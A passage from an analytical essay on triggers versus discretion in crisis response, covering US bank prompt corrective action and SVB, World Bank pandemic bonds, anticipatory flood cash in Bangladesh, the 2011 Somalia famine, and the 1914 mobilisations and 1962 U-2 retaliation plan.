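Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated the cost of the remaining delay. They applied a stricter rule, based on capital after deductions for bad loans, to 433 banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014. On average, the banks would have crossed its threshold 12 to 18 months before they closed. Earlier closure could have saved up to $18.5 billion, or 37% of the FDIC's costs. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, also favours an indicator that takes bad loans into account, partly because depositors could track it themselves.

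The $18.5 billion is a maximum, and the sample contains only banks that closed. A stricter rule would also have closed some banks that survived, and the estimate leaves out the cost of closing them. If the figures from the GAO's model were right, about four in five banks with a 20% risk of failure would have survived the year, so such mistakes could be common. An indicator this unreliable is a poor reason to close a bank, but it is a good reason to stop the bank from paying dividends or growing, because regulators can easily lift those restrictions if the warning turns out to be wrong.

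There is also an economic argument for forbearance. In the model of *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (2005), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, regulators should be lenient if a collapse in the value of borrowers' collateral is unlikely enough, and otherwise close problem banks promptly. To follow this advice, a regulator needs to know how likely a collapse is, but the people who let the thrifts stay open also believed that a recovery was likely.

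### Silicon Valley Bank

At the end of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, was well capitalised. It failed ten weeks later, on 10 March 2023, without setting off the capital trigger.

SVB's deposits had roughly tripled during the technology boom, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds with government backing. The bonds were unlikely to default, but they lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules allowed SVB to record most of them at their original cost because it intended to hold them until they matured. At the end of 2022, the hidden loss on those bonds was about $15 billion, and the whole company had about $16 billion of equity. Subtracting the loss from the equity leaves about 0.5% of the company's assets, far below the 2% at which the law requires a regulator to act.

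A trigger based on market values would therefore have fired months before the collapse. But it would also have fired at other banks, since rising rates had caused large hidden losses across the industry, and most of those banks survived. SVB was unusual because more than 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, which gave customers a reason to run, and many of them knew one another, so they could quickly hear that others were withdrawing their money.

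On Wednesday 8 March SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on Friday. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning. Two days of withdrawals would have taken more than four-fifths of the deposits, whereas prompt corrective action relies on quarterly figures and allows 90 days for the final step. Regulators had told the GAO for its 2011 review that banks with sudden liquidity problems (shortages of ready cash) often failed before they reached the capital trigger.

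Supervisors warned SVB about weaknesses in its liquidity management in November 2021, 16 months before it failed, so they had time to act even though the capital trigger had not been tripped. In 2022 they began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed SVB to improvements, but they had not finished it by March 2023. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In a review published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) found that its staff had not fully appreciated SVB's vulnerabilities as the bank grew, and had not done enough about those they identified. "Federal Reserve supervisors failed to take forceful enough action," said Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

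Barr also blamed a change in supervisory policy that had lowered standards and made staff less assertive. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog found conclusions like this the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. A change of attitude is hard to measure, and supervisors were also slow in 2008 and in the 1980s, under quite different policies. They seem to hesitate whenever a bank is still profitable, which is when intervention is cheapest but hardest to justify to the bank.

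### The Sunday guarantee

On Friday the FDIC promised insured depositors their money by Monday, but everyone else would have to wait to learn how much they would recover. By Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had decided to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed that day. They did not protect shareholders. The Fed also offered other banks loans of up to a year against their bonds, counting the bonds at face value instead of their lower market price.

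No threshold required any of this. The law normally requires the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, but it allows an exception if following that rule would endanger the financial system. The exception applies only if the boards of the FDIC and the Fed each recommend it by a two-thirds majority and the Treasury secretary then approves it after consulting the president. Officials made this discretionary decision over a weekend because Congress had settled the procedure and the powers long before. Advance planning also sped up South Korea's decision on coronavirus tests.

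Depositors had access to all their money on Monday morning, so technology firms that banked at SVB could pay their staff. The guarantee's effect on other banks is less certain. Withdrawals slowed at many of them, but First Republic had lost more than $100 billion in deposits by the end of March and failed on 1 May. The run might have spread much further without the guarantee, but nobody can know.

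In November 2023 the FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors at the two banks cost $16.3 billion, which it recovered through a special charge on other banks, mostly large ones. The estimate excludes any effect on future behaviour. Companies with large deposits now have more reason to expect a rescue and less reason to check whether their bank is sound, which is another instance of the time-inconsistency problem.

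The Federal Reserve's review covers events only up to 8 March, so it examined officials' slow use of discretion over several years but not the guarantee, which they decided on within three days. This difference in speed is much like the one Healy and Malhotra found among voters. By the Sunday the damage was visible and officials would have been blamed for doing nothing, whereas in 2021 an official who restrained a popular, profitable bank would have had nothing to show for it.

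### Triggers and judgement since 2023

In his cover letter, Barr promised changes to both regulation and supervision, as Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) noted. He wanted supervisors to act faster and to be able to demand more capital or liquidity from badly managed banks.

The trigger has hardly changed. In 2011 the GAO recommended that regulators consider adding other triggers, and the regulators generally agreed, but in June 2026 the categories still depended only on capital, according to the eCFR. The Fed can choose to treat a bank as one category lower if the bank has failed to correct a poor rating for management, liquidity or exposure to interest rates. For a bank as well capitalised as SVB, this would only have lowered its category to "adequately capitalised".

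Regulators have instead moved to limit supervisors' judgement. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to reserve formal criticism mainly for practices likely to cause material financial harm. The Fed gave its own examiners similar instructions that autumn. Supporters argue that examiners had spent too much time on paperwork and procedures. SVB's case gives that argument some force, since 31 findings did not make the bank deal with its interest-rate risk. However, an examiner who must first show that serious harm is likely will find it harder to act against a bank whose risks are still profitable, and the capital trigger will not force action in the meantime.

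## Money paid out on a trigger: pandemic bonds and flood forecasts

The capital trigger for American banks usually fires late because it measures losses already recorded in a bank's accounts. Emergency aid can also depend on measures that lag behind events. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) relied on counts of cases and deaths, and it allocated its insurance money for Covid-19 in late April 2020, nearly three months after the WHO declared an emergency. In July 2020, a flood scheme in Bangladesh relied on a river forecast instead, and most of the households it helped received their money before the water peaked.

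### How the pandemic bonds worked

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had shown how slowly donors raised money for poor countries. The facility had a cash window, from which a steering committee could make grants, and an insurance window, which paid only if an outbreak met fixed conditions.

In July 2017 the Bank arranged $425 million of insurance, mostly by selling bonds. Investors collected interest for three years, but if an outbreak met the conditions, they would lose some or all of their investment and the money would go to the affected countries. For taking this risk they earned premiums of 6.9% or 11.5%, funded by donors, according to Bloomberg Markets' *Do Pandemic Bonds Work?*

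For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold:

- at least 250 cases in total;
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- confirmed cases making up more than 20% of all cases;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- exponential growth of cases in the borrowing countries, as calculated by AIR Worldwide, an independent modelling firm.

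The safer class of bond was harder to trigger. It required more than 2,500 deaths, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, and only a sixth of it covered coronaviruses. The insurance could therefore pay at most $195.84 million for Covid-19, made up of all $150 million of the riskier class and a sixth of the $275 million in the safer one.

### Ebola and Covid-19

In August 2018 an Ebola outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A year later it had killed more than 1,800 people, and Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out* reported that bondholders were still collecting interest. The insurance had not paid out because it required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and nearly all the deaths were in one.

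The cash window did pay, giving $11.4 million for an earlier Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for this one in 2019. That was closer to what Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, had promised in 2017, that cash would be ready to go out "with the first case" of Ebola. But Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) points out that the bonds were never meant to pay at the first sign of an outbreak. The insurance followed its terms in the Congo, but those terms were a poor match for the way the Bank had advertised the facility.

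Covid-19 met every condition, but slowly. The outbreak had far exceeded the required numbers of cases and deaths by the time it passed the 12-week mark on 23 March 2020, according to Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds. Only the growth condition remained unmet. Cases first grew fast enough in the week that began on 31 March, but AIR Worldwide had to compare that week with the next one, so its report was dated 16 April. On 27 April the steering committee divided the $195.84 million among 64 countries, which received between $1 million and $15 million each. They had received all the money by 30 September.

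Including China's figures probably contributed to the delay. China is one of the borrowing countries, so its deaths helped the outbreak reach 250 deaths early, but its falling case numbers in March would have held down the combined growth rate while the virus was spreading elsewhere.

The waiting period did more damage than any of the numerical thresholds could have. A disease that doubles every six days doubles 14 times in 12 weeks, growing about 16,000-fold. By the threshold formula given earlier, no case count is low enough to make up for that delay.

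### Why investors wanted strict conditions

The bonds were *parametric*, meaning that they paid according to measured quantities rather than anyone's assessment of the harm. If the payout had depended on the Bank's judgement, investors could reasonably have feared that the Bank, whose purpose is to get money to poor countries, would call every bad outbreak a pandemic. The WHO supplied the data and an outside firm did the calculation. Investors also needed to estimate how often they would lose their money, so the Bank and the WHO chose thresholds using historical data on each disease. In Artemis' *PEF cat bonds to speed up emergency response to pandemics*, Thomas Thumerer of Munich Re, a reinsurer that worked on the deal, counted designing a suitable trigger among the deal's "numerous challenges".

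Verification did not require such a late trigger, since investors can check a first confirmed case as easily as a 250th death. The waiting period and the growth test made payouts rarer, which made the insurance cheaper. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* gives cost as a likely reason for the growth condition. It adds that the PEF was supposed to fill the gap between an initial outbreak and large-scale relief, so the designers may have wanted it to pay somewhat late.

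Insurance costs more when its trigger fires more often. If investors provide $150 million of cover and lose all of it once in 20 years on average, they have to charge at least $7.5 million a year to break even. If a more sensitive trigger fires once in three years, they have to charge at least $50 million a year, and donors might as well keep the $150 million in an account and spend it themselves. Insurance is good value against rare disasters, but a trigger that fires early will often fire for outbreaks that stay small, and it is cheaper to pay for those in cash. On this view the PEF was right to have a cash window as well as an insurance window, but the cash window paid out only $61.4 million in total.

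The Bank's main defence is that the insurance paid out early for the countries it covered. When the trigger fired, the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total. Donors had also paid $107.2 million in premiums and got $195.84 million back. The point about timing is partly right, since most of those countries were still at the start of their epidemics. But poor countries tested few people, and their share was low partly because rich countries had so many cases. The money was also not available to spend on the day the trigger fired.

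Olga Jonas, an economist who had coordinated the Bank's work on avian flu, was the best-known critic. She wrote in *Nature*, as quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, that the Bank had to make a payout less likely in order to attract investors. She would have preferred to help poor countries build the capacity to intervene early. The PEF's rules did not allow that, because countries could use its money only for responding to an outbreak, not for preparing for one. An unaffected neighbour of an affected country could get nothing. Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argues that the designers had to choose between sometimes overreacting and waiting until a pandemic was certain, and chose to wait. It recommends a simpler facility that pays for small outbreaks more often, and accepts that this would cost more.

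The critics have the stronger argument on timing, although some of them blame the use of private investors for what was a decision about how much to spend. The Bank did not renew the insurance when the bonds matured in July 2020, and it closed the PEF in April 2021.

### Cash before the flood

River floods are easier to forecast than epidemics. On the Jamuna, in northern Bangladesh, floodwater can be measured upstream days before it arrives. In 2020 the United Nations used this warning time to test *anticipatory action*, in which agencies agree in advance which forecast will trigger a response, what each of them will do, and where the money will come from. Under the plan, the World Food Programme (WFP) would send cash, and other UN agencies would provide hygiene kits, animal feed and storage. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund had set money aside.

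*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme's two triggers, both tied to a single gauging station. The first was a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance that the river would stay above a flow expected only once in five years for at least three days. This trigger was met on 4 July and started the preparations. WFP staff began telephoning households on existing aid lists to check their names, addresses and mobile payment accounts. The second trigger was a five-day forecast that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. It was met on 11 July and committed WFP to paying.

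The longer forecast is less reliable, so it triggers only telephone calls, which cost little if the flood does not come. By the time WFP has to spend large sums, the forecast is much more reliable.

WFP sent the first payments on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. The flood reached villages at different times, and households had their money an average of seven days before the local peak, though the study's abstract gives five days. Cash from the same UN fund had arrived 100 days after the peak of the 2019 flood.

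WFP paid 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, enough for two weeks' food. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* gives the value of each payment as about $53 at market rates, so the transfers totalled roughly $1.2 million, excluding delivery costs.

Because it moved quickly, WFP had time to sign up only one mobile payment company, bKash, and households without a working bKash account got nothing. WFP reached 38,000 households by telephone and paid about three-fifths of them.

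### What the household study found

That restriction gave the researchers a comparison group. Ten to 12 weeks after the payments, Pople and colleagues surveyed by telephone 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 from the same aid lists that it had excluded because of their accounts. They compared households within the same village.

| Outcome | Without the cash | With the cash |
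|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last row comes from a smaller survey five months after the flood and relies on people's memories. Households that received the cash also lost somewhat fewer animals and crops. By the second survey, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, though adults in the paid households were eating better. The benefits were modest, but the payment was also modest and the flood was one of the longest in decades.

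The study was not a randomised experiment. The paid households were slightly better educated, and the researchers had no data on anyone's income or assets before the flood. People who keep a payment account working may also be better organised in other ways. The results held among respondents with no schooling, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant.

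A more serious limit on timing is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it cannot show that $53 before a flood helps more than $53 afterwards. The best evidence on this comes from differences in when households were paid. WFP sent its last payments on 30 July, about a week after the most common date of the local peak, yet these households did about as well on most measures as those paid on 14 July. Their extra preparation was close to zero, as one would expect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Among households paid on 14 July, each additional day before the local peak seemed to improve children's meals and life satisfaction slightly, but neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

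There is only weak evidence that paying households a few days earlier helps, but stronger evidence that paying them three months earlier does, because unpaid households were worse off at about the time conventional aid would have reached them. The flood also lasted so long that even the money sent on 30 July arrived during it.

Pople and colleagues cannot separate the value of the money from the value of the warning either. WFP did not tell households that a flood was coming, but an unexpected payment in the monsoon season may have made some suspect it.

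### When the forecast is wrong

The forecast flood came in 2020, so the study has no data on what happens when WFP pays and the river stays low. Pople and colleagues argue that little would be lost, because the recipients are poor and would spend most of the money on food in any year. That is plausible for cash, but more would be lost if a false alarm led people to evacuate or a farmer to sell her animals early.

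The survey gives a rough idea of errors at a smaller scale. Among the unpaid households, 87% reported water at or above floor level, so about one in eight in the target area escaped flooding indoors. A trigger that relies on one gauge will pay some people whose homes stay dry.

Forecasts in Bangladesh are unusually good, thanks to decades of investment and favourable geography. A scheme like this would produce more false alarms elsewhere, and nobody has established how accurate a forecast must be before paying on it works better than paying quickly after the disaster. False alarms also divert money from people already in need, and a family that goes hungry this month as a result can fairly complain. *Five levels of famine prevention* describes the difficulty of weighing future risks against needs that aid agencies already know about.

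### Somalia in 2011

Donors to Somalia had excellent warnings in 2010 and 2011 and complete discretion over how to respond. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) reports that two monitoring bodies issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings between August 2010 and July 2011. One of these bodies was the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds.

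The warnings became more specific over time. In December 2010, one called for "preemptive action" to protect livelihoods and avoid a costlier emergency later, according to ENN, a network of nutrition specialists. On 15 March 2011, FEWS NET warned that food would be critically short until May or June even if the spring rains were average, and that in the worst case there would be famine in parts of southern Somalia. The rains failed, and on 20 July the UN declared a famine in two regions. It added four more areas over the next two months. About 258,000 people died.

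Donors had given $309 million to the year's appeal for Somalia by the day of the declaration and $625 million a month later, so they gave more in that month than in the previous seven. Australia followed the same pattern. It contributed A$3 million to a pooled fund for Somalia in March, then announced A$25 million for the region on the day of the declaration and A$42 million five days later, according to its foreign ministry's *Evaluation of Australia's response to the Horn of Africa humanitarian crisis, 2011*.

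Most donors treated the UN's declaration of famine as a trigger for paying, although none had promised to. The declaration was about as late as a trigger could be, because the UN declares a famine only when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, 30% of children are acutely malnourished and two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. *Facing famine*, a study of how Somalis experienced the crisis, concludes that the worst of the dying was probably over by the time of the declaration.

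Some of the reasons for waiting were reasonable at the time. DFAT notes that Somalia had often come close to disaster without a famine, that an earlier harvest had been good, and that newer donors looked to Britain and the United States to lead. Officials also hoped for rain. Bailey's interviews with donors and aid workers suggest a motive that is harder to defend, which was fear of blame. An official who funded aid for a crisis that never came could be blamed for wasting public money, but nobody would be held personally responsible for a famine that many governments had failed to prevent. One donor told him that the February warning was "not useful to unlock resources", and a forecaster said that donors cared only about total mortality.

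The fear of waste was probably excessive. Bailey cites estimates for droughts in neighbouring countries. In the Wajir district of Kenya, a single emergency response would cost $257 million and early action $85 million. In southern Ethiopia, the figures were $1,614 million and $209 million. If early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of a crisis is above a third in Wajir or 13% in southern Ethiopia. Early action would rarely remove the need for any emergency response, so the true break-even points are higher, but donors could still have afforded several false alarms.

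Politics mattered at least as much as caution. Al Shabaab, an Islamist group that the United States had designated a terrorist organization, controlled the worst-affected areas. Under American law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached the group. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew support. WFP had pulled out of the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food. Al Shabaab then banned it from returning.

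Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, recommend funds that pay out on warning triggers agreed in advance, so that agencies do not have to wait for a political decision. In 2011, such a trigger would have supplied only the money, which is one of five things they say a timely response needs. The other four are agencies on the ground, access to the people affected, the capacity to help them, and protection from prosecution.

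### Why one scheme was early

The pandemic bonds' written rules required deaths before a payout, and donors in Somalia chose to wait for deaths before acting. Replacing discretion with a trigger does not produce earlier action if the trigger depends on the same evidence that hesitant officials were waiting for. The Bangladesh scheme acted on a forecast, which was no harder to check, because anyone could verify that on 4 July the agreed model put the chance of a flood above 50%. FEWS NET's March alert could have served as a trigger in the same way. Pandemics are harder to forecast, because there is no equivalent of an upstream river gauge to show what a new virus will do in ten days. A facility designed to act early in a pandemic has to respond to a handful of cases and will often be wrong.

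How sensitive a trigger can be depends on who bears the consequences of a false alarm. Once a pandemic bond is triggered, bondholders lose their investment even if the pandemic turns out not to be serious, so they demand a higher return in advance to cover that risk. In Somalia, a false alarm could have damaged an official's career. The UN fund in Bangladesh had already received its money from donors, and a mistaken payment would have gone to a poor family that could use it. An aid fund can therefore accept a sensitive trigger that investors would refuse or accept only at an unaffordable price.

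Preparation explains much of the remaining difference. In Bangladesh, the first payments came three days after the second trigger because WFP had already chosen the amount, had lists of names and had spent a week checking accounts. The PEF's committee took ten days after AIR Worldwide's announcement to divide up the money, and the transfers then took up to five months. In southern Somalia, money released in March would have been of little use to WFP, which could not enter. Donors could have sent it to the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and Islamic charities, which al Shabaab still allowed to work there, but they would have had to arrange that before the rains failed.

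## July 1914 and October 1962: prior decisions in war crises

The pandemic bonds and the capital rule for banks acted too late, but a prepared military response can start too readily and then be very hard to stop. In the summer of 1914 Europe's armies had detailed mobilisation plans, and a week after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, five great powers were fighting. In October 1962 American leaders agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site in Cuba if enemy fire brought down one of their reconnaissance planes. Four days later a missile brought one down, but President John F. Kennedy did not order the strike.

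### How one mobilisation led to another

To mobilise, a government recalled its reservists, equipped them and sent them to the frontier by rail. Everyone assumed that whoever finished first could strike first, and might win before the other side was ready. According to the National Archives in Britain, each unit had to leave on a pre-arranged train at a set day and hour. France alone needed 10,000 trains. Staff officers spent months on the timetables and could not easily write new ones during a crisis.

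Alliances linked the powers' mobilisation plans. A military convention of 1892 required France and Russia to mobilise all their forces at once, without consulting each other first, if Germany or one of its allies mobilised. In 1909 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told Austria that Germany would mobilise its whole army if Russia mobilised. These promises resembled triggers, but a monarch or cabinet still had to sign each order, and France did not mobilise when Austria, Germany's ally, called up part of its army in late July 1914.

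Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Russia was huge and had fewer railways, so German planners thought it would need about six weeks to assemble its full strength. Their plan, usually named after Moltke's predecessor Alfred von Schlieffen, sent seven of Germany's eight armies west to defeat France in that time. Each day that Russia prepared and Germany did not made the plan less likely to work.

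Germany's planned route to France ran through neutral Belgium, where the fortress of Liège blocked the railways. The German army therefore had to seize Liège in the first days of mobilisation, before the Belgians could reinforce it. Russia and France could mobilise and then keep their troops behind the frontier, but Germany could not without abandoning its plan. Ham's *War by train timetable* compares sending the first train to pressing the nuclear button today. The comparison fits Germany better than Russia, whose tsar cancelled a general mobilisation on the same day he approved it.

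### From 28 July to 4 August

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, a month after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to its throne. Russia had already begun secret preparations to defend Serbia. Moltke warned in a memorandum that Germany's military position was worsening every day.

On 29 July Russia ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria. Tsar Nicholas II also approved a general mobilisation, which would include the forces facing Germany, but withdrew it that evening after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had believed the Russians were bluffing, but news of the partial mobilisation changed his mind. At 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement.

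Later on 30 July, Russia's generals and its foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded the tsar to order general mobilisation after all. The generals argued that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the trains they needed for a full one. That evening Moltke urged Austria to mobilise against Russia immediately, which contradicted Bethmann's message of the night before.

Russia's order for general mobilisation became public on 31 July. Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising and asked France whether it would stay neutral. Austria ordered its own general mobilisation.

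France and Germany both mobilised on the afternoon of 1 August, and Germany declared war on Russia. Shortly after the Kaiser signed the mobilisation order, he received a telegram from his ambassador in London suggesting that Britain would stay neutral, and keep France neutral too, if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east instead. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that the result would be a disorderly crowd without supplies. By Moltke's account, the Kaiser answered that Moltke's uncle, who had led the army to victory over France in 1870, would have given him a different reply.

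Wilhelm and Moltke compromised by agreeing that the trains would continue west and the troops might go east afterwards. Wilhelm also ordered a division that was about to enter Luxembourg to halt. Late that night, a telegram from King George V showed that there was no British offer, and Wilhelm told Moltke to do as he liked.

Moltke's answer was only partly true. The General Staff had kept a separate plan for deploying in the east but stopped updating it in 1913. Hermann von Staabs, who had run the army's railway section, later wrote a book arguing that he could have moved much of the army east. Nobody tested his claim, because the offer was a misunderstanding. But if the army could not change direction in August 1914, that was largely because the staff had chosen to keep only one plan.

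German troops occupied Luxembourg on 2 August, and Germany demanded free passage through Belgium. Belgium refused on 3 August, and Germany declared war on France the same day. The German army crossed the Belgian border on 4 August, and Britain entered the war that night.

### Timetables or choices

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). He saw this as a warning for the nuclear age, writing in *War by Time-Table* that "the deterrent failed to deter".

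In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a published exchange, the American historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that politicians knew the risks they were taking and that the timetables did not leave them helpless. Russian ministers approved their first military preparations on 24 and 25 July and tried to keep them secret, which they would not have needed to do if they had thought them harmless. On 30 July the French urged Russia to claim that it was slowing its preparations while it continued them.

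The German and French governments were prepared to give up some military advantage for a political one, so timetables did not fully determine their decisions. German leaders expected to strike first but wanted their public to believe that they were defending the country against Russia, according to The Conversation's *Was Europe really ready for World War I?* Bethmann therefore preferred to let Russia mobilise first, although Moltke worried about every lost day. French ministers likewise wanted Germany to appear the aggressor.

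Trachtenberg largely agrees with the other side that Russia's general mobilisation cut short negotiations that might have succeeded. But those negotiations had become serious only because armies were preparing. Bethmann put pressure on Austria after he learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, and Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, became more active at about the same time. Military preparations made the threats believable and also made war more likely.

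Two other contributors, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, put more of the responsibility on Germany. Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war in 1914 to a limited punishment of Serbia, because they expected Russia to become too strong later. If he is right, the order of the mobilisations explains little, since Germany would have found another occasion to fight.

Taylor's claim is therefore too strong as an account of why the war happened, but it explains well why leaders had so few ways out after 30 July. The urgency came from a mistaken belief that attackers would win short, decisive wars. Van Evera (1984) found that Europeans increasingly held this belief even though machine guns and barbed wire had given defenders a large and growing advantage. Moltke had doubts, and in 1905 he predicted a long and exhausting struggle against France alone. If the General Staff had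 planned a defence instead, Germany could have mobilised and waited, as its neighbours could. The politicians of 1914 chose to run great risks, but the plans officers had made years earlier left them little time to reconsider.

### The decision of 23 October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. American U-2 planes photographed the missile sites from high altitude, within reach of Soviet surface-to-air missiles (SAMs). On the morning of 23 October, Kennedy and his advisers, a group known as the ExComm, discussed what to do if a SAM hit a U-2.

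The evidence for what they decided is unusually good, because Kennedy secretly recorded the meetings. Welch and Blight note in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that no other participant knew of the recording, except possibly the president's brother Robert, the attorney general. According to History News Network, the tapes show that Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, long a standard source, is unreliable.

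In the University of Virginia Press transcript of the recording, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposes that the air force track each U-2 minute by minute and report a loss within about 15 minutes. Eight aircraft on alert could then destroy the SAM site within two hours of the shot, so that Washington could announce the loss and the strike almost together. One participant doubts that they could identify the right site, and another thinks it does not really matter.

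The official minutes describe an advance plan with a strong presumption in favour of using it, which was less automatic than a trigger. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, if there was a clear indication of hostile action, "the recommendation will be for immediate retaliation" against the most likely SAM site. Kennedy would still have to decide, and McNamara could act for him only if the president was unavailable and the evidence of "hostile Cuban action" was very clear. If attacks continued after one retaliation, the group expected to strike the other SAM sites too, but had not definitely decided to.

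The military chiefs had meanwhile worked out a rule that allowed for a longer wait. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JSC meetings, October 23*, they wanted one or two flights a day to continue until a second U-2 was lost. They would then attack every SAM site, but only if they judged the rate of losses unacceptable. Later that morning their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, returned from the White House with the ExComm's version, which replaced theirs.

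Kennedy expected enemy planes to respond by strafing the crowded airfields in Florida, and asked for photographs to see how exposed the American aircraft were. The group chose not to say publicly what it would do if a U-2 was lost. It planned to threaten all the SAM sites only after destroying the first one, so the threat could protect only a second plane.

### Kennedy's decision to wait

On 27 October the military chiefs heard at 2.03 p.m. that a U-2 was 30 to 40 minutes overdue, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*. During a meeting that began at 4 p.m., the ExComm received confirmation that a missile had killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The two-hour response had already failed, and McNamara said it was too late to attack that evening, so the ExComm had to consider whether to strike at dawn.

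History News Network's *October 27, 1962* recounts that General Taylor reminded Kennedy of the earlier agreement and urged him to attack the site. McNamara also wanted to attack. But when Taylor put the question to the other chiefs that evening, General Curtis LeMay of the air force said they had "little to gain and a lot to lose". The army's General Earle Wheeler feared that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might respond with a nuclear missile. Taylor replied that if retaliation had been wise on the 23rd, it should be as wise on the 27th. The note-taker pointed out that Taylor was misremembering the chiefs' position.

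LeMay and the other chiefs opposed hitting a single site because it would invite retaliation while leaving the nuclear missiles in place. They instead wanted a much larger air strike by 29 October, followed by an invasion.

Kennedy seems to have postponed the retaliation step by step without formally cancelling it. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* reports that he ordered the next day's reconnaissance to go ahead without fighter escort. Bundy recorded in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* that the response would depend on whether anyone fired on those planes and on replies from Khrushchev and U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations. By 9 p.m. Kennedy had replaced one conditional plan with another that allowed time for an answer. If the planes came under fire on Sunday and he knew the result of U Thant's talks, the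 United States should bomb the SAM sites, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee*.

That evening he also sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, with a secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, Robert Kennedy warned that if American planes returned fire, "a chain reaction will quickly start". Khrushchev agreed the next morning to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

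Kennedy got that answer by waiting overnight, but he still did not know why the plane had been attacked. In *Memorandum from Thomas L. Hughes (INR) to Rusk, October 27*, Hughes guessed that Moscow wanted to stop American reconnaissance and improve its bargaining position, though he could not rule out that a fighter had brought the plane down. Soviet sources later showed that air defence officers in Cuba had fired without permission from Moscow. Khrushchev was furious and forbade any more firing without his direct order. An American strike on the site would have killed Soviet soldiers in retaliation for an attack Khrushchev had not wanted.

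Kennedy took risks by waiting. Most of the low-level flights on 27 October had met ground fire, so continuing them exposed more pilots to it. The chiefs decided not to send U-2s the next day, which reduced what the Americans could see. Photographs taken on the 27th showed missiles on their launchers, with a second load ready. If Khrushchev had refused the offer, Kennedy would have faced the same choice with more missiles ready to fire, and Moscow might have concluded that it could shoot down planes without consequences. The settlement makes his patience look safer than it was. It also followed a generous offer, so waiting alone may not have been enough.

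In another accident on the same day, an American U-2 flew over Soviet territory near Wrangel Island because of a navigational error, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. "There's always some SOB who doesn't get the word," Kennedy remarked. The flight would have triggered any Soviet rule that treated an intrusion during a crisis as the start of an attack.

### When the threat can react

An opponent, unlike an epidemic, can react to a threshold, for example by staying just below it. In late July 1914, Russia secretly prepared for war as far as it could without the measures counting as mobilisation, so that its army would be further ahead when Germany reacted. Struggling banks do something similar when they delay reporting losses to avoid setting off the capital trigger.

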